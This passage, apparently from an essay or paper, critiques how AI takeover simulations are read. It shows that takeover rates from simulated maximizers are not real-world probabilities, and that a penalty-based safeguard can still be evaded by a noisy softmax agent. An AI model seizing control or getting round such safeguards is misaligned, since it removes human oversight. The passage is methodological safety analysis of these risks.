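
The defence fails once someone treats the simulation's results as forecasts. Suppose simulated maximizers take control in 95% of runs, and other systems would do so in 0.5%. If 1% of real systems are like the maximizers, the overall rate is 1.4%, and if half are, it is 48%. The simulation provides the 95%, but the overall rate also depends on how common maximizer-like systems are and how the others behave.

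Running many hand-written utility functions does not solve this, because the results depend on which functions the modeller chose. If 70 of 100 lead to a takeover, 70% would be a probability for real systems only if the list reflected how often training produces each objective, and if real systems pursued their objectives in the same way as the simulated agents.

A safeguard that stops a maximizer may not stop a less consistent agent, even though modellers sometimes treat the maximizer as a worst case. Suppose an agent chooses between R, worth 2, and F, worth 1, and a penalty lowers the value of R to −1. A fixed-objective agent then always chooses F. A softmax agent with λ = 2.57 still chooses R in about 0.6% of rounds, so it has a 44% chance of choosing R at least once in 100 rounds. Modellers who test a safeguard on a maximizer should therefore also test it on noisy and context-dependent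 agents.
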